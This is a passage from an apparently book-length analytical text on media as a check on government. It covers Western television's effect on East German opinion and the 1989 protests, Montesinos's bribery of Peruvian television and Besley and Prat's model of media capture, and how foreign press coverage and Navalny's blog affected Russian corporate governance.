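East Germans had, if anything, easier access to foreign news than Poles. About 85 per cent of viewers could watch Western television, and Western radio reached the whole country, according to *The role of external broadcasting in a closed political system* (Meyen and Scheu, 2011). In the early 1960s youth squads tore down aerials that pointed west, but by the mid-1970s the party tolerated viewing. Nearly all workers belonged to a state-run union federation that did not strike.

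Hills and distance kept Western television signals from reaching most of the Dresden district in the south-east and part of the north-east. Other East Germans called these areas the "valley of the clueless". *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany* (Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka, 2026) counts 25 of the country's 215 counties as having no reception.

Kern and Hainmueller used Dresden as a comparison group. Their data came from a confidential survey by a state youth research institute between November 1988 and February 1989. The 3,564 respondents, who came from eight districts and had an average age of 23, filled in unmarked forms and put them in a sealed urn. In Dresden, 64 per cent said they never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent elsewhere.

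A direct comparison of viewers with non-viewers shows almost no difference in support for the regime. But viewers had chosen to watch, just as wartime listeners had chosen to tune in to the BBC, so Kern and Hainmueller compared places instead. In its simplest form their estimate is

effect = (average support where reception was good − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching where reception was good − share watching in Dresden).

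If average support were 0.10 points higher outside Dresden and the share of viewers were 66 percentage points higher, the estimated effect of watching would be about 0.15 points. This estimate applies to the roughly 62 per cent of the sample who watched if they could receive the signal and otherwise did not. It is valid only if no other difference between Dresden and the other districts affected political opinions.

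With controls for age, sex and parents' occupations, watching West German television *raised* support for the regime by about 0.2 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, whether measured by belief in Marxism-Leninism, attachment to East Germany or agreement with the way the state used its power. Dresden appeared similar to other districts on two dozen social and economic measures and had voted much like them in 1946, before television arrived. People rarely moved between counties, so keen viewers had not simply left Dresden. A 1984 survey gave similar results, including when Kern and Hainmueller replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a town in the other area without reception.

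They attribute the result to entertainment. Viewers were about 0.4 points happier with their leisure options on a five-point scale. They also felt slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because they had seen its unemployment and crime, but this difference could be due to chance. Meyen and Scheu interviewed more than 100 former East Germans, most of whom had likewise wanted to relax after work and suspected both sides of propaganda. In the experiment with uncensored internet in Beijing, discussed later, access alone also did little to make people want political news.

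Applications to emigrate, which put applicants' jobs at risk, show the same pattern. Within the Dresden district, counties without Western television averaged 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. The comparison covers only 16 counties, and the pattern is less clear across the whole country. East Berlin had excellent reception but the second-highest application rate of the eight districts in 1988. Kern and Hainmueller also cite officials in Weissenberg, who claimed that residents had withdrawn all their applications after putting up an illegal satellite dish. Those officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had reason to exaggerate.

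The survey covered young people in quiet times, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Gläßel and Paula (2020), in *Sometimes less is more*, studied the weeks before the revolution, when thousands of East Germans were leaving through other countries. They matched weekly ratings of East German television with the daily content of West German news, and found that viewers who could catch their own state's broadcasters misreporting the exodus disapproved of the censorship. The two findings are compatible, because people who watched West German television for films and quiz shows on most evenings could also use it to check their own state's news.

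There is also some evidence of more lasting effects on opinion. Hartmann, in a doctoral dissertation, finds that Western reports on pollution could increase East Germans' concern about it and affected whether they were active in environmental groups. Friehe, Müller and Neumeier, in *Media's role in the making of a democrat*, report that after reunification extremist parties won smaller shares of the vote in places that had received Western television. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka find fewer murders and arson attacks against foreigners in those places. However, all of this work relies on the same two corners of the country, and the more ways those corners are found to differ from the rest, the harder it is to be sure that television caused each difference.

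### Whether reception spread the protests

In the autumn of 1989, demonstrations grew from a few thousand people in Leipzig to hundreds of thousands across East Germany. Many accounts give West German television a leading role. On 9 October two activists secretly filmed the crowd in Leipzig from a church tower, a West German journalist smuggled the tape out, and East Germans saw it on Western news the next evening. The footage left the country and returned by foreign broadcast, much as news had in Poland. People in other towns should have learned from it that 70,000 had marched without the police opening fire.

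Kern (2011), in *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes*, matched the counties without television reception with similar ones that had it, and found that protests reached them no later and no less often. We would expect a difference if television had spread the protests. *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (The Monkey Cage, 2011) raised the possibility that the matched counties differed in some other way, but could not suggest how.

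Kern returned to the question with Charles Crabtree and David Darmofal, and they summarised the results in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They modelled signal strength over the actual terrain and compiled data on 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, mostly from police and secret police records rather than newspapers. After accounting for more than 20 characteristics of each county, they still detected no effect of reception on protests, before or after the Wall fell.

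Grdešić (2014), in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, followed events over time and reached a different answer. In the first phase of the revolution, more West German coverage of protests was associated with an increase in protest. East German television also reacted to what the Western stations showed. This doesn't prove that television caused the increase, because coverage also rises when journalists follow crowds. But it reveals a weakness in the comparison between counties, because if Western coverage pushed East German television into reporting the protests, viewers in Dresden felt some of its effect without receiving the signal. They could also hear Western radio or telephone relatives in Leipzig. Kern and his colleagues therefore have good evidence that local television reception added little, but much weaker evidence about foreign news as a whole.

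Earlier evidence from East Germany is no more favourable to radio. In June 1953 a strike by East Berlin building workers became a national uprising within a day. *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, by Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, compared municipalities with stronger and weaker signals from RIAS, the American station in West Berlin. It found no evidence that the station had spread the protests, although both sides credited it, and suggests that social ties mattered more. Soviet tanks put the uprising down, and no independent union came out of it.

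### How far organisation explains the difference

The East German local elections of May 1989 fit the idea that East Germans lacked an organisation more than they lacked facts. Church and civic groups attended the public vote counts, added up the votes cast against the official list and showed that the government's figure of almost 99 per cent approval was false. Western media carried the findings back into the country. Prosecutors rejected the complaints, and at first only a small monthly protest in Berlin followed. Courts convicted some of those responsible only after the communist state had collapsed. In Poland eight years earlier, workers across the country had gone on strike within eight days of the beatings in Bydgoszcz.

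Yet the East German government fell within weeks in the autumn of 1989, without any union leading the opposition. Soviet troops stayed in barracks, Hungary had opened its border to the west, and the crowds became too large to disperse without a massacre. Organisation on the Polish scale was evidently not necessary to bring down a government that had lost Soviet backing. The advantage of such organisation shows in 1980, when Soviet backing was still firm and Polish workers nevertheless won concessions that no East German group came near to winning.

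Even that comparison can't isolate the union's effect, because the two countries differed in too many other ways. Poland had a powerful Church, private farms and a record of successful strikes. East Germany had a larger secret police for its size, several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers, and a richer Germany next door where discontented people could hope to move. The broadcasts also differed. Radio Free Europe used reports from Poland to make programmes about Poland, whereas West German television mainly served West Germans. Foreign radio also helped Solidarity to form, so it makes little sense to treat the broadcasts and the union as separate factors.

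### The broadcaster's own sponsor

The Polish government could jam Radio Free Europe, but the power to close it lay with the American government, which paid for it. In 1976 the station merged with Radio Liberty, which broadcast to the Soviet Union. The combined organisation, RFE/RL, is a private non-profit company funded by grants from Congress. Meyen and Scheu write that President Clinton nearly closed it in 1993 but backed down after protests from, among others, Václav Havel, the Czech president and former dissident.

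In March 2025 President Trump ordered deep cuts at the US Agency for Global Media, which passes on RFE/RL's grants, and the agency then terminated RFE/RL's funding. For-UA's *Конгрес США, всупереч позиції Трампа, погодив фінансування*, a Ukrainian news report, describes what followed. RFE/RL sued, and in April a federal court ordered the administration to restore 12 million dollars that Congress had already approved. RFE/RL's lawyers had said it would have to stop work in June without the money. For 2026 the administration asked for 153 million dollars to wind down the whole agency, but congressional negotiators agreed on 653 million, including 112.5 million for RFE/RL. Trump signed the spending bill into law, according to The Independent's *Radio Free Asia resumes China broadcasts after Congress restores funding*.

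RFE/RL has therefore survived, with a smaller reach inside the European Union. Its Hungarian office closed in November 2025, and Novinite's *U.S. Congress to Cut Funding for Radio Free Europe Bulgaria* reported that the Bulgarian and Romanian offices would close on 31 March 2026. The courts have also checked the administration's treatment of Voice of America, which the government runs directly. In November 2026 a federal appeals court held that the administration had illegally fired the broadcaster's director, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026). RFE/RL's 2026 funding covered the fiscal year that ended on 30 September, and it has to ask Congress for funding for each later year.

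## Peru, 1990–2000: the price of silencing each check on government

The communist governments of Poland and East Germany could ban a newspaper. In Peru under President Alberto Fujimori, independent newspapers, opposition parties, elections and courts all remained legal, so his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed many of the people who ran them. He kept receipts and filmed many of his meetings. Economists have used these records to compare what he paid to neutralise each check on the government. A model of media bribery helps explain why he paid far more for television than for Congress or the courts.

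### Why each outlet can charge as if it were the only one

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, imagine a government with something to hide and several news outlets that have found proof of it. Outlets can publish only what they can prove. If even one of them publishes, all voters learn the truth and the government loses the next election. Before that happens, the government privately offers each outlet money to keep quiet. The outcome depends on four quantities:

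- *n* is the number of independent outlets.
- *a* is what an outlet would earn from the story if it alone published it. If *m* outlets publish, each earns *a/m*.
- *τ* (tau) is what the government has to spend for an owner to gain one dollar. It is high where laws and prosecutors make such payments difficult.
- *r* is what staying in office is worth to the government.

With five outlets, it might seem enough to offer each one *a/5*, which is what it would earn if all five published. But an owner who expects the other four to stay silent can refuse the money, run the story alone and earn the whole of *a*. Each owner therefore demands at least *a*, which costs the government *τa*. Silencing four of the five would be pointless, since the fifth would inform everyone, so the government buys either all the outlets or none. It buys them all if

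*n × τ × a < r*.

Suppose an exclusive story is worth $2 million, *τ* is 1.5 and staying in office is worth $20 million. Silencing each outlet then costs the government $3 million. It would pay $18 million to silence six outlets. A seventh would raise the total to $21 million, more than office is worth, so the government would pay nobody and the story would come out. If owners had accepted payment for only their ordinary share of the audience, the total would have been $3 million for any number of outlets.

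A government can also pay an owner before anyone has found a scandal. An owner who cares only about average income will accept *q × a*, where *q* is the chance that proof will emerge. Besley and Prat expect *τ* to be lowest for state media and highest for private companies with many shareholders. Owners with other businesses are easier to pay because a favourable regulation can replace cash. Rulers in South Africa and Hungary later kept *τ* low in the same way, through friendly owners and state advertising.

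### What Montesinos paid

Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 as a political novice, during hyperinflation and a war with the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path. He put the national intelligence service, the SIN, under Montesinos, a disgraced former army officer who had worked as a lawyer for drug dealers. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution. He was re-elected in 1995, and by 1998 Montesinos's main task was to get Fujimori a third term.

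McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, compiled a record of the bribes paid in those last years from receipts, transcripts of the tapes, congressional investigations, testimony and interviews. Each month, a majority in Congress cost less than $300,000, judges roughly $250,000 and television more than $3 million. Most of the bribed politicians received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and senior judges between $5,000 and $10,000. Channel 4, which had the largest audience, received $1.5 million a month, five times the bill for Congress.

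Channel 2 received $500,000 a month. McMillan and Zoido give a similar figure for Channel 5, but they also list a $9 million contract for it. If that contract covered six months, as the other two channels' contracts did, it would come to $1.5 million a month. The smaller channels received share purchases, business deals and help in court. One tabloid charged by the item, at $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

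Channel 2's owners signed their contract on 6 November 1999, and it ran until election day, 9 April 2000. McMillan and Zoido reproduce it in full in an earlier draft of their article. The owners agreed to review every news programme with an unnamed "Contractor" before it aired, to get his written approval before broadcasting any interview with a candidate, and to let him veto any journalist. He would owe them 1 per cent extra for each day that he paid late. No court would have enforced this contract, so Montesinos relied on other incentives. The monthly payments gave the owners something to lose, and the tapes would incriminate anyone who denounced him as well as Montesinos himself.

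Louis-Sidois and Mougin (2023) distinguish between influencing what journalists investigate and suppressing their stories just before publication. Montesinos did both. He paid Channel 9 $50,000 to dismiss two journalists, Cecilia Valenzuela and Luis Iberico, but the dismissals did not stop either of them. By 2000 Valenzuela was running an internet news agency that investigated links between the SIN and arms traffickers, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001). Iberico entered Congress for an opposition party and later helped make public the tape that brought Montesinos down.

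### One channel against one judge

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos bribed twelve opposition members to change sides, so no single defector could threaten the majority by switching back. He paid another five to stay in their own parties as informants. If one member refused or asked for too much money, Montesinos could try another of the 69 in opposition.

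Judges were replaceable in much the same way. The Supreme Court decided by majority, so Montesinos needed only three of its five judges. In the lower courts, he had some power to assign a sensitive case to a friendly judge. An honest judge could still have spoken out, but the bribed television channels would have ignored her and the tabloids would have attacked her.

Television channels were not interchangeable in this way. Paying Channel 4 did not stop Channel 2 from broadcasting a damaging report, so every owner could demand a high price however many others Montesinos had already bought. Besley and Prat's model rests on this reasoning, and McMillan and Zoido treat it as one of two reasons the television bribes were so high.

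Their other reason is that citizens who might remove a government, like workers deciding whether to strike, need to know what others know. Economists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A television broadcast comes close to making a government's crimes common knowledge, because viewers know that millions of others are watching the same programme. About 95 per cent of households in Lima had a television.

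Montesinos seems to have reasoned similarly. On one tape he dismisses *El Comercio*, the country's most respected newspaper, because it printed only 80,000 copies, and says that Channel 4 worries him because it reaches two million people. He bought the outlets with the most viewers, along with tabloids for poorer readers, but not the newspapers that were investigating him. This differs from a version of Besley and Prat's model in which outlets choose how much to spend on investigation and the government bribes only those that investigate most.

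### Whether a high price means an important check

McMillan and Zoido conclude from the size of the bribes that television was the strongest check on the government, reasoning that people reveal what matters to them by what they will pay for it. They accept that the owners' wealth partly explains the larger bribes, since channel owners were much richer than judges and a few thousand dollars a month would not have tempted them. But they argue that the channels were deeply in debt, which is supposedly why their owners took the money, and that owners with sounder finances might have demanded even more.

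That reply doesn't settle the matter, because Besley and Prat disagree with McMillan and Zoido about what sets an outlet's price. In Besley and Prat's model the price is *τa*, which depends on what the story would earn the outlet and not on how much it would hurt the government. If that model is right, the bribes prove only that Montesinos valued silence at more than $3 million a month. He might have valued the courts just as highly and been able to buy them for less. McMillan and Zoido assume that in bargaining each owner also gets a share of what silence is worth to the government, so the price rises with that value. Tapes of Montesinos haggling, and sometimes giving way, fit this second model somewhat better but don't prove it.

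The figures for judges are also weak. The receipts add up to about $100,000 a month, and this assumes the judges were paid monthly like everyone else. The other $150,000 of the $250,000 estimate is a guess about 26 judges for whom no amounts survive. These gaps make it hard to say whether the courts cost more than Congress. They cast little doubt on the finding that television cost more than either, because the true total for judges would have to be about twelve times the estimate to match the total for television.

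A more serious problem is that Montesinos had means of control besides cash. By 1997 the government had moved 73 per cent of judges onto provisional appointments, which allowed it to dismiss them, and a judge who fears dismissal needs a smaller bribe. He controlled the army mainly through promotions. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy. A ranking of institutions by the size of their cash bribes would put the army near the bottom, even though it could have overthrown the government in a day.

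The prices therefore support the narrower conclusion that Montesinos had to pay heavily for television because he could not control it cheaply by other means. How he spent his time is better evidence of television's importance. He claimed to meet the channel owners every day at 12.30 to plan the evening news. At a 1999 meeting, one of his generals said that without control of television they could do nothing. Both men were describing what they feared, and they could have been mistaken.

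### The seizure of Channel 2

Channel 2's owners in 1999 controlled it because the government had driven out the previous owner, Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born businessman who had become a Peruvian citizen. His channel supported the government at first, but in 1997 it reported that SIN agents had been tortured for talking to the press and that Montesinos's income was far higher than his salary. Ivcher later said that he had already refused an offer of $19 million to give the government a veto over his news programmes.

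On 13 July 1997 the government took away Ivcher's citizenship, according to Loyola Law School's *Ivcher Bronstein v. Peru*. Peruvian law barred foreigners from owning television channels, so a compliant judge could give control of his channel to minority shareholders who depended on Montesinos. Two of them later signed the contract for $500,000 a month.

Besley and Prat's government can offer money but cannot punish a refusal. Ivcher's case suggests a change to the model. If the government can seize an outlet at a cost of *k*, it will never pay more than *k* for that outlet's silence, and the condition for capture becomes

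*n ×* (the smaller of *τa* and *k*) *< r*.

In the earlier example, seven outlets were safe because silencing them would have cost $21 million. If the government could seize each one for $2.5 million, the total would fall to $17.5 million and the government would silence all seven. The threat of seizure alone also lowers the price of an owner's silence, because an owner who refuses may lose his company instead of earning *a*. Having many outlets then protects the news only if courts, protesters or foreign governments make seizure expensive.

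Seizing Channel 2 did the government some political damage. People demonstrated in Lima, Peru's bishops condemned the decision, and the United States House of Representatives passed a resolution against it. When the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took up the case, Fujimori withdrew Peru from its jurisdiction. Ivcher got the channel back only after the government fell, but McMillan and Zoido think the damage gave the other owners bargaining power. The payments to Channel 2's new owners also suggest this, because they were large even though Montesinos had already shown what he could do to a disobedient channel.

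Smaller outlets could face force without being offered any money. In February 2000, officials confiscated Radio 1160's equipment just after the station rebroadcast an interview in which Fujimori's former wife accused him of corruption. They said they were collecting a $113,000 debt, but the station had already offered to pay it.

On 29 February, *El Comercio* reported that Fujimori's coalition had forged more than a million signatures to register him as a candidate. Prosecutors then accused the paper of misusing public funds and tried to transfer control to minority shareholders who supported Fujimori, much as a judge had done with Channel 2. The lead prosecutor dropped the case on 30 March for lack of evidence. The paper's report did not stop Fujimori from running or from starting a third term on 28 July.

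### The tape on Channel N

The owners of *El Comercio* launched a cable news channel, Channel N, in 1999. It had only tens of thousands of subscribers because most Peruvians could not afford the monthly fee. It was the only private channel that Montesinos did not buy, perhaps because he thought it too small to matter or realised that its owners valued their reputation too highly to sell. The millions he paid the other channels kept opposition candidates off the most popular ones until the election was over. That money would have been wasted if one honest outlet were enough to inform every voter, as Besley and Prat assume.

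Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape from his office that showed him paying Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. Iberico and another opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, obtained the tape, and Olivera showed it to reporters in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly. Activists set up large screens in the streets for people who did not subscribe, and viewers there could see how many others were watching.

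Montesinos ordered the other channels to play the story down and warned their owners that they would fall with him, but they soon showed the tape too. By then so many people had seen or heard about it that silence would have looked absurd. Kouri had also gone on television to claim the money was a personal loan. Another possible reason is that some owners had stopped receiving their monthly payments, since the known contracts ended in April.

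On 16 September Fujimori announced that he would dismantle the SIN and hold new elections without standing himself. Hundreds of people gathered outside the presidential palace after the address, according to The Independent, and Jungle World, a German weekly, reported that the trade unions had called a national day of action for 28 September. Fujimori made his main concession before either, so the events do not perfectly fit McMillan and Zoido's description of a popular uprising. The tape certainly gave the public common knowledge of the bribery, though. Fujimori may also have expected larger crowds, since many people had already protested against the election, which he had won in a runoff that his opponent boycotted as fraudulent.

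The tape also turned Fujimori and Montesinos against each other. Fujimori threatened to dismiss Montesinos, who replied that he could "set the prairie on fire", apparently meaning that he would release other tapes. Congressmen and officials then had to decide whether to stay loyal. Common knowledge could matter to them as much as to protesters, because leaving a ruler is safer when others are leaving too. By November the opposition controlled Congress. On 20 November Fujimori faxed his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo, but Congress rejected the resignation so that it could dismiss him as morally unfit. About 1,600 people from Montesinos's network later faced criminal charges, and a court convicted Montesinos.

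Routine reporting had not caused any of this. *El Comercio*'s evidence of forged signatures had led to condemnation in Peru and abroad, but Fujimori had stayed in office. The proof that finally hurt him came from an insider, and an earlier leak shows how easily such proof could be lost. In May 2000 a newspaper columnist, Fabián Salazar, said a source close to the SIN had given him videos of Montesinos meeting election officials. Before he could take them to foreign election observers, four men tied him up, cut his wrist with a saw and set fire to his office. Some pro-government media disputed his account, but CPJ's sources thought the attackers had probably come because of the videos.

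Channel N's importance is also hard to judge. *La República*, another newspaper that Montesinos had not bought, printed a transcript of the Kouri tape the next day, so the story would have come out anyway. But Montesinos had years of practice in answering printed accusations with denials and accusations of his own. He could not easily explain away video of himself counting out money, and Peruvians needed a channel willing to show it.

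Recordings do not always bring down a government. In the same year, an opposition politician in Ukraine released audio that a bodyguard had secretly recorded in President Leonid Kuchma's office. Kuchma could be heard ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes, and a voice demanded the removal of Georgy Gongadze, a journalist who was found beheaded in a forest. Kuchma controlled television and the newspapers, so the transcripts circulated on the internet. Thousands of people protested, but he waited for the protests to fade and stayed in office. McMillan and Zoido add that Fujimori was already weak when the Kouri tape appeared. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2 per cent a year since 1998, and anger over the election had already united his opponents.

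## Russia since 1999: foreign newspapers and the conduct of companies

In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, the economists Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2006) studied whether newspaper coverage affected how Russian companies treated outside shareholders. They followed 98 occasions, mostly between 1999 and 2002, on which the people running a company acted against those shareholders, and checked which companies later backed down and which newspapers had covered them.

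Russian courts at that time were easy to corrupt, and insiders often enriched themselves at other shareholders' expense. A common method was dilution, in which a company sells new shares cheaply to its managers' associates. If the company doubles the number of shares this way, an outside investor's 10 per cent stake falls to 5 per cent. Other companies kept shareholders from voting. In 1999, the oil producer Tomskneft moved a shareholder meeting on the day it was due to a place most shareholders could not reach in time. A hydroelectric company in Krasnoyarsk warned shareholders to bring ballot papers it had not sent them. Some of these actions broke no Russian law, but Dyck and colleagues counted any that could seriously harm outside investors.

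### What makes a manager hold back

Dyck and colleagues start from a simple condition for deterrence. A manager will drop a harmful plan only if

*private benefit < Σ (pᵢ × RCᵢ) + π × P*

where Σ means adding up over every audience *i*, and

- *pᵢ* is the chance that the audience learns of the action and believes the report.
- *RCᵢ* is what a bad reputation with that audience would cost the manager.
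- *π* is the chance that the authorities enforce the rules.
- *P* is the penalty if they do.

Suppose the head of an oil company can make $50 million by selling new shares cheaply to his brother's firm. His business acquaintances in Moscow have a 90 per cent chance of hearing about it, but they do the same themselves, so their disapproval would cost him only $5 million. Foreign banks would charge him an extra $80 million on a loan he needs, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that they will find out. There is also a 5 per cent chance that the regulator will impose a $60 million penalty. The expected cost, in millions of dollars, is

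0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 15.5

so he goes ahead. If a Moscow newspaper tells all his acquaintances, the cost rises by only half a million dollars. If the *Financial Times* raises the banks' chance of learning and believing the story to 80 per cent, the cost rises to $71.5 million and he should drop the plan. A newspaper can also increase the other terms, for example by embarrassing a regulator into acting.

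A manager who correctly predicted the harm from bad publicity would never start something he later had to undo, so researchers would have no reversals to study. Dyck and colleagues think Russian managers misjudged that harm because they had grown up with Soviet newspapers and did not expect the foreign press to hurt them. The study therefore covers a few years in which managers were still learning how much damage bad publicity could do.

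### How Hermitage got its stories printed

Much of the bad publicity came from Bill Browder, whose Hermitage Fund was the largest foreign investor in Russian shares. After Russia defaulted on its debts in 1998, he began investigating companies the fund had invested in and giving his findings to Western reporters.

Browder's most prominent target was Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company. His head of research bought a copy of Moscow's company registration database from a street hawker and used it to work out who owned the firms that had received Gazprom's assets. In October 2000 the *Financial Times* reported that people close to Gazprom's past and present managers, including their children, owned more than half of a construction company to which Gazprom had awarded large contracts. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Gazprom had sold its 51 per cent stake in a gas venture for the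 equivalent of $284. Minority shareholders valued the lost reserves at $345 million.

Two days after the *Financial Times* article, the securities regulator confirmed that it had asked Gazprom for an explanation. Gazprom's board soon began to require its approval for such transfers, minority shareholders won an audit, and in May 2001 the government replaced the chief executive. The audit was a limited victory because the board gave the work to Gazprom's existing auditor, PwC. Hermitage later sued PwC, alleging that its report was false and misleading, and lost.

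To get coverage, Browder would offer a reporter a small part of a story and say that a competitor would get it in three days. He also filed lawsuits that he expected to lose, because newspapers could report an allegation made in court with less risk of a libel suit. By his own count, he lost 31 of 32. Few newspapers could have paid for the research behind these stories, but Hermitage could because it had so much money invested.

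### Whether the coverage made companies back down

To measure the effect of coverage, Dyck and colleagues needed a list of violations that did not come from newspapers. They used a weekly bulletin in which Troika Dialog, a Moscow investment bank, described company decisions that might hurt shareholders. The bank stopped publishing it in July 2002 after lobbying by clients who disliked the publicity. The researchers began with 480 events and removed repeats, minor matters and unclear cases, leaving 98. The company or the authorities substantially corrected the harm in 11 cases and partly corrected it in another 17.

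The *Financial Times* or *The Wall Street Journal* covered 17 of the 98 violations. Ten of those 17 (59 per cent) ended in at least a partial correction, compared with 18 of the other 81 (22 per cent). After adjusting for factors such as the company's size and the type and severity of the violation, Dyck and colleagues estimate that one more article in either paper raised the chance of full correction by about 5 percentage points.

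But the worst abuses probably attract both more reporters and more determined opponents, so the coverage itself might make no difference. Dyck and colleagues dealt with this by using Hermitage's holdings at the end of 1998, before most of the violations and before Browder's press campaigns. Hermitage lobbied reporters only about companies it had invested in, so its early holdings increased coverage of some companies for reasons unrelated to how serious a later violation was. The effect estimated from this extra coverage alone was about twice the ordinary estimate, but it was much less precise and only just statistically significant by the usual standard.

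Chicago Booth illustrates the method with two companies that tried to dilute their shareholders in 1998. Hermitage had a large stake in Sidanco, an oil holding company, but none in MGTS, the Moscow telephone company. Major international publications ran fourteen articles about Sidanco, and the company reversed the dilution. They ran only three about MGTS, whose share issue quickly won approval.

This method works only if Hermitage's holdings affected the outcome solely through newspapers. That is doubtful, because Hermitage also went to court and persuaded other shareholders to join its demand for the Gazprom audit, and those efforts may explain part of the effect. The sample is also small, with only 20 violations at companies in which Hermitage held shares. The study is good evidence that foreign coverage helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

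Violations also became less common. In the first half of 1999, about 15 per cent of the companies in Hermitage's portfolio committed one, but by the end of the period none did. Among other companies the rate fell from 4 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Managers may have learned to fear exposure, as Dyck and colleagues argue. But some insiders may already have taken what they wanted, and Troika's clients were pressing it to say less.

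### Which readers mattered

Coverage in Russian newspapers had no detectable effect, and neither did coverage in *Vedomosti*, a Russian-language business daily that was a joint venture of the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. *Vedomosti* probably had a similar reputation for accuracy to the foreign papers, so its result is evidence against the explanation that readers simply distrusted Russian newspapers, which rival tycoons used to attack one another. Dyck and colleagues conclude that the foreign papers' power came from their audience. Their sample is too small to rule out a modest effect from *Vedomosti*, but it makes an effect as large as the foreign papers' unlikely.

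Russian papers also helped indirectly, which this comparison doesn't capture. Hermitage's presentation on Gazprom cites *Vedomosti* and *Izvestia* as sources for two of its charts. Their reporting may have had little direct effect on companies, but it supplied facts that affected them after reaching readers abroad.

Russian businessmen had several reasons to care about foreign opinion. The 1998 default had almost shut their companies out of international capital markets. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who ran the oil company Yukos, said that he needed cheap capital and that a company with outside shareholders would be harder to nationalise. Others wanted a safe place to go if they fell out with the Kremlin, or acceptance by the Western elite, which bad press could put at risk. The World Economic Forum in Davos, for example, withdrew its invitation to the metals tycoon Oleg Deripaska after newspapers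 reported on lawsuits accusing him of bribery and money laundering. Zingales, in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, adds that coverage works only when it exposes behaviour that violates widely accepted norms. Foreign investors thought it wrong to cheat minority shareholders, whereas many Moscow businesspeople took it for granted.

Foreign readers could refuse to invest but could not cancel a share issue. Regulators or courts intervened in 10 of the 28 successful cases and politicians in 4. In 8 more, the company gave way to strong opponents, such as the European development bank that had lent money to the truck maker Kamaz. In the other 6, the company seems to have relented on its own. Since 18 of the 28 cases had no coverage in the two foreign papers, these totals are weak evidence of how foreign coverage worked. Matching the study's lists by company suggests that officials intervened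 in about 6 of the 10 covered successes.

Some of those officials wanted to act but needed a reason. Browder said that the head of the securities regulator, Dmitry Vasiliev, sometimes asked him to raise specific points in the press, because Vasiliev could respond to a public scandal but could not be seen to start one. Vasiliev resigned in October 1999, complaining that he lacked support. President Vladimir Putin also used foreign criticism for his own reasons. When Western papers attacked the management of the national electricity company, he took the opportunity to reduce the power of its head, Anatoly Chubais, a political rival. Foreign coverage was most useful when somebody in the Russian state already wanted the same result.

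### Navalny's blog

Alexei Navalny, who later led the opposition to Putin, had almost no readers when he began blogging in 2008 about corruption in state-controlled companies. He bought a few shares in these companies so he could demand documents and sue. In 2008 Transneft, which runs Russia's oil pipelines, spent more on charity than on capital investment but refused to name the recipients. Navalny contacted leading Russian charities, and none reported receiving any of the money. The story attracted wide attention, and in 2011 the company began to disclose where its donations went.

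*Social media and corruption* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Sonin, 2016) studied Alexei Navalny's posts from January 2008 to August 2011, before he turned mainly to politics. It compared share prices just before and after each post, leaving out posts about companies that other media had already mentioned. According to the American Economic Association's *Holding corrupt institutions accountable* (2018), prices fell within three hours. A post reduced the company's return for the day by 0.33 percentage points, or by up to 1.26 points if it mentioned the company at least five times.

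Navalny might have chosen to post on days when shares were about to fall anyway. Enikolopov and colleagues checked this by looking at days when cyberattacks shut down the whole blogging platform for hours. Companies' shares did no better or worse on days when the attacks prevented him from posting than on days when he chose not to. This suggests he was not timing his posts to the market.

A lower share price does little to punish the managers of a state-controlled company, because the government holds most of the shares and appoints the board that appoints them. A fall in price therefore doesn't show that the posts changed how companies behaved, and the evidence that they did is weaker. *Political Effects of the Internet and Social Media* (Enikolopov, 2019) presents figures from the published study in which each additional prominent post in a quarter was associated with a 3.3-percentage-point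 higher chance of a change in management and a 7-point lower chance of a continuing conflict with minority shareholders. The researchers warn against drawing strong causal claims from these results, since a company already in trouble could both attract Navalny's attention and dismiss its managers.

The blog does show that Russian-language reporting could hurt companies, which Dyck and colleagues had not found. But the two studies measured different responses. Investors could sell their shares within minutes of reading a post, while reversing a bad decision required the company or an official to act.

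### When the state is behind the violation

The 98 cases provide little evidence about what happens when the government itself is responsible. Dyck and colleagues removed 47 events from their list, largely because the government, not the company's insiders, had caused the harm. In one of these, the state kept a large shareholder off a company's board, citing security. Their results therefore describe private wrongdoing that the state might be willing to correct.

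A good foreign reputation could do much less against the state, as Khodorkovsky's experience shows. His company, Yukos, hired a Western public relations firm in 1999, became more open about its finances and won praise in the foreign press. Police arrested Khodorkovsky in 2003 anyway, and the state took over most of Yukos. Dyck and colleagues believe his reputation made these actions more damaging to Putin, but evidently not enough to deter him.

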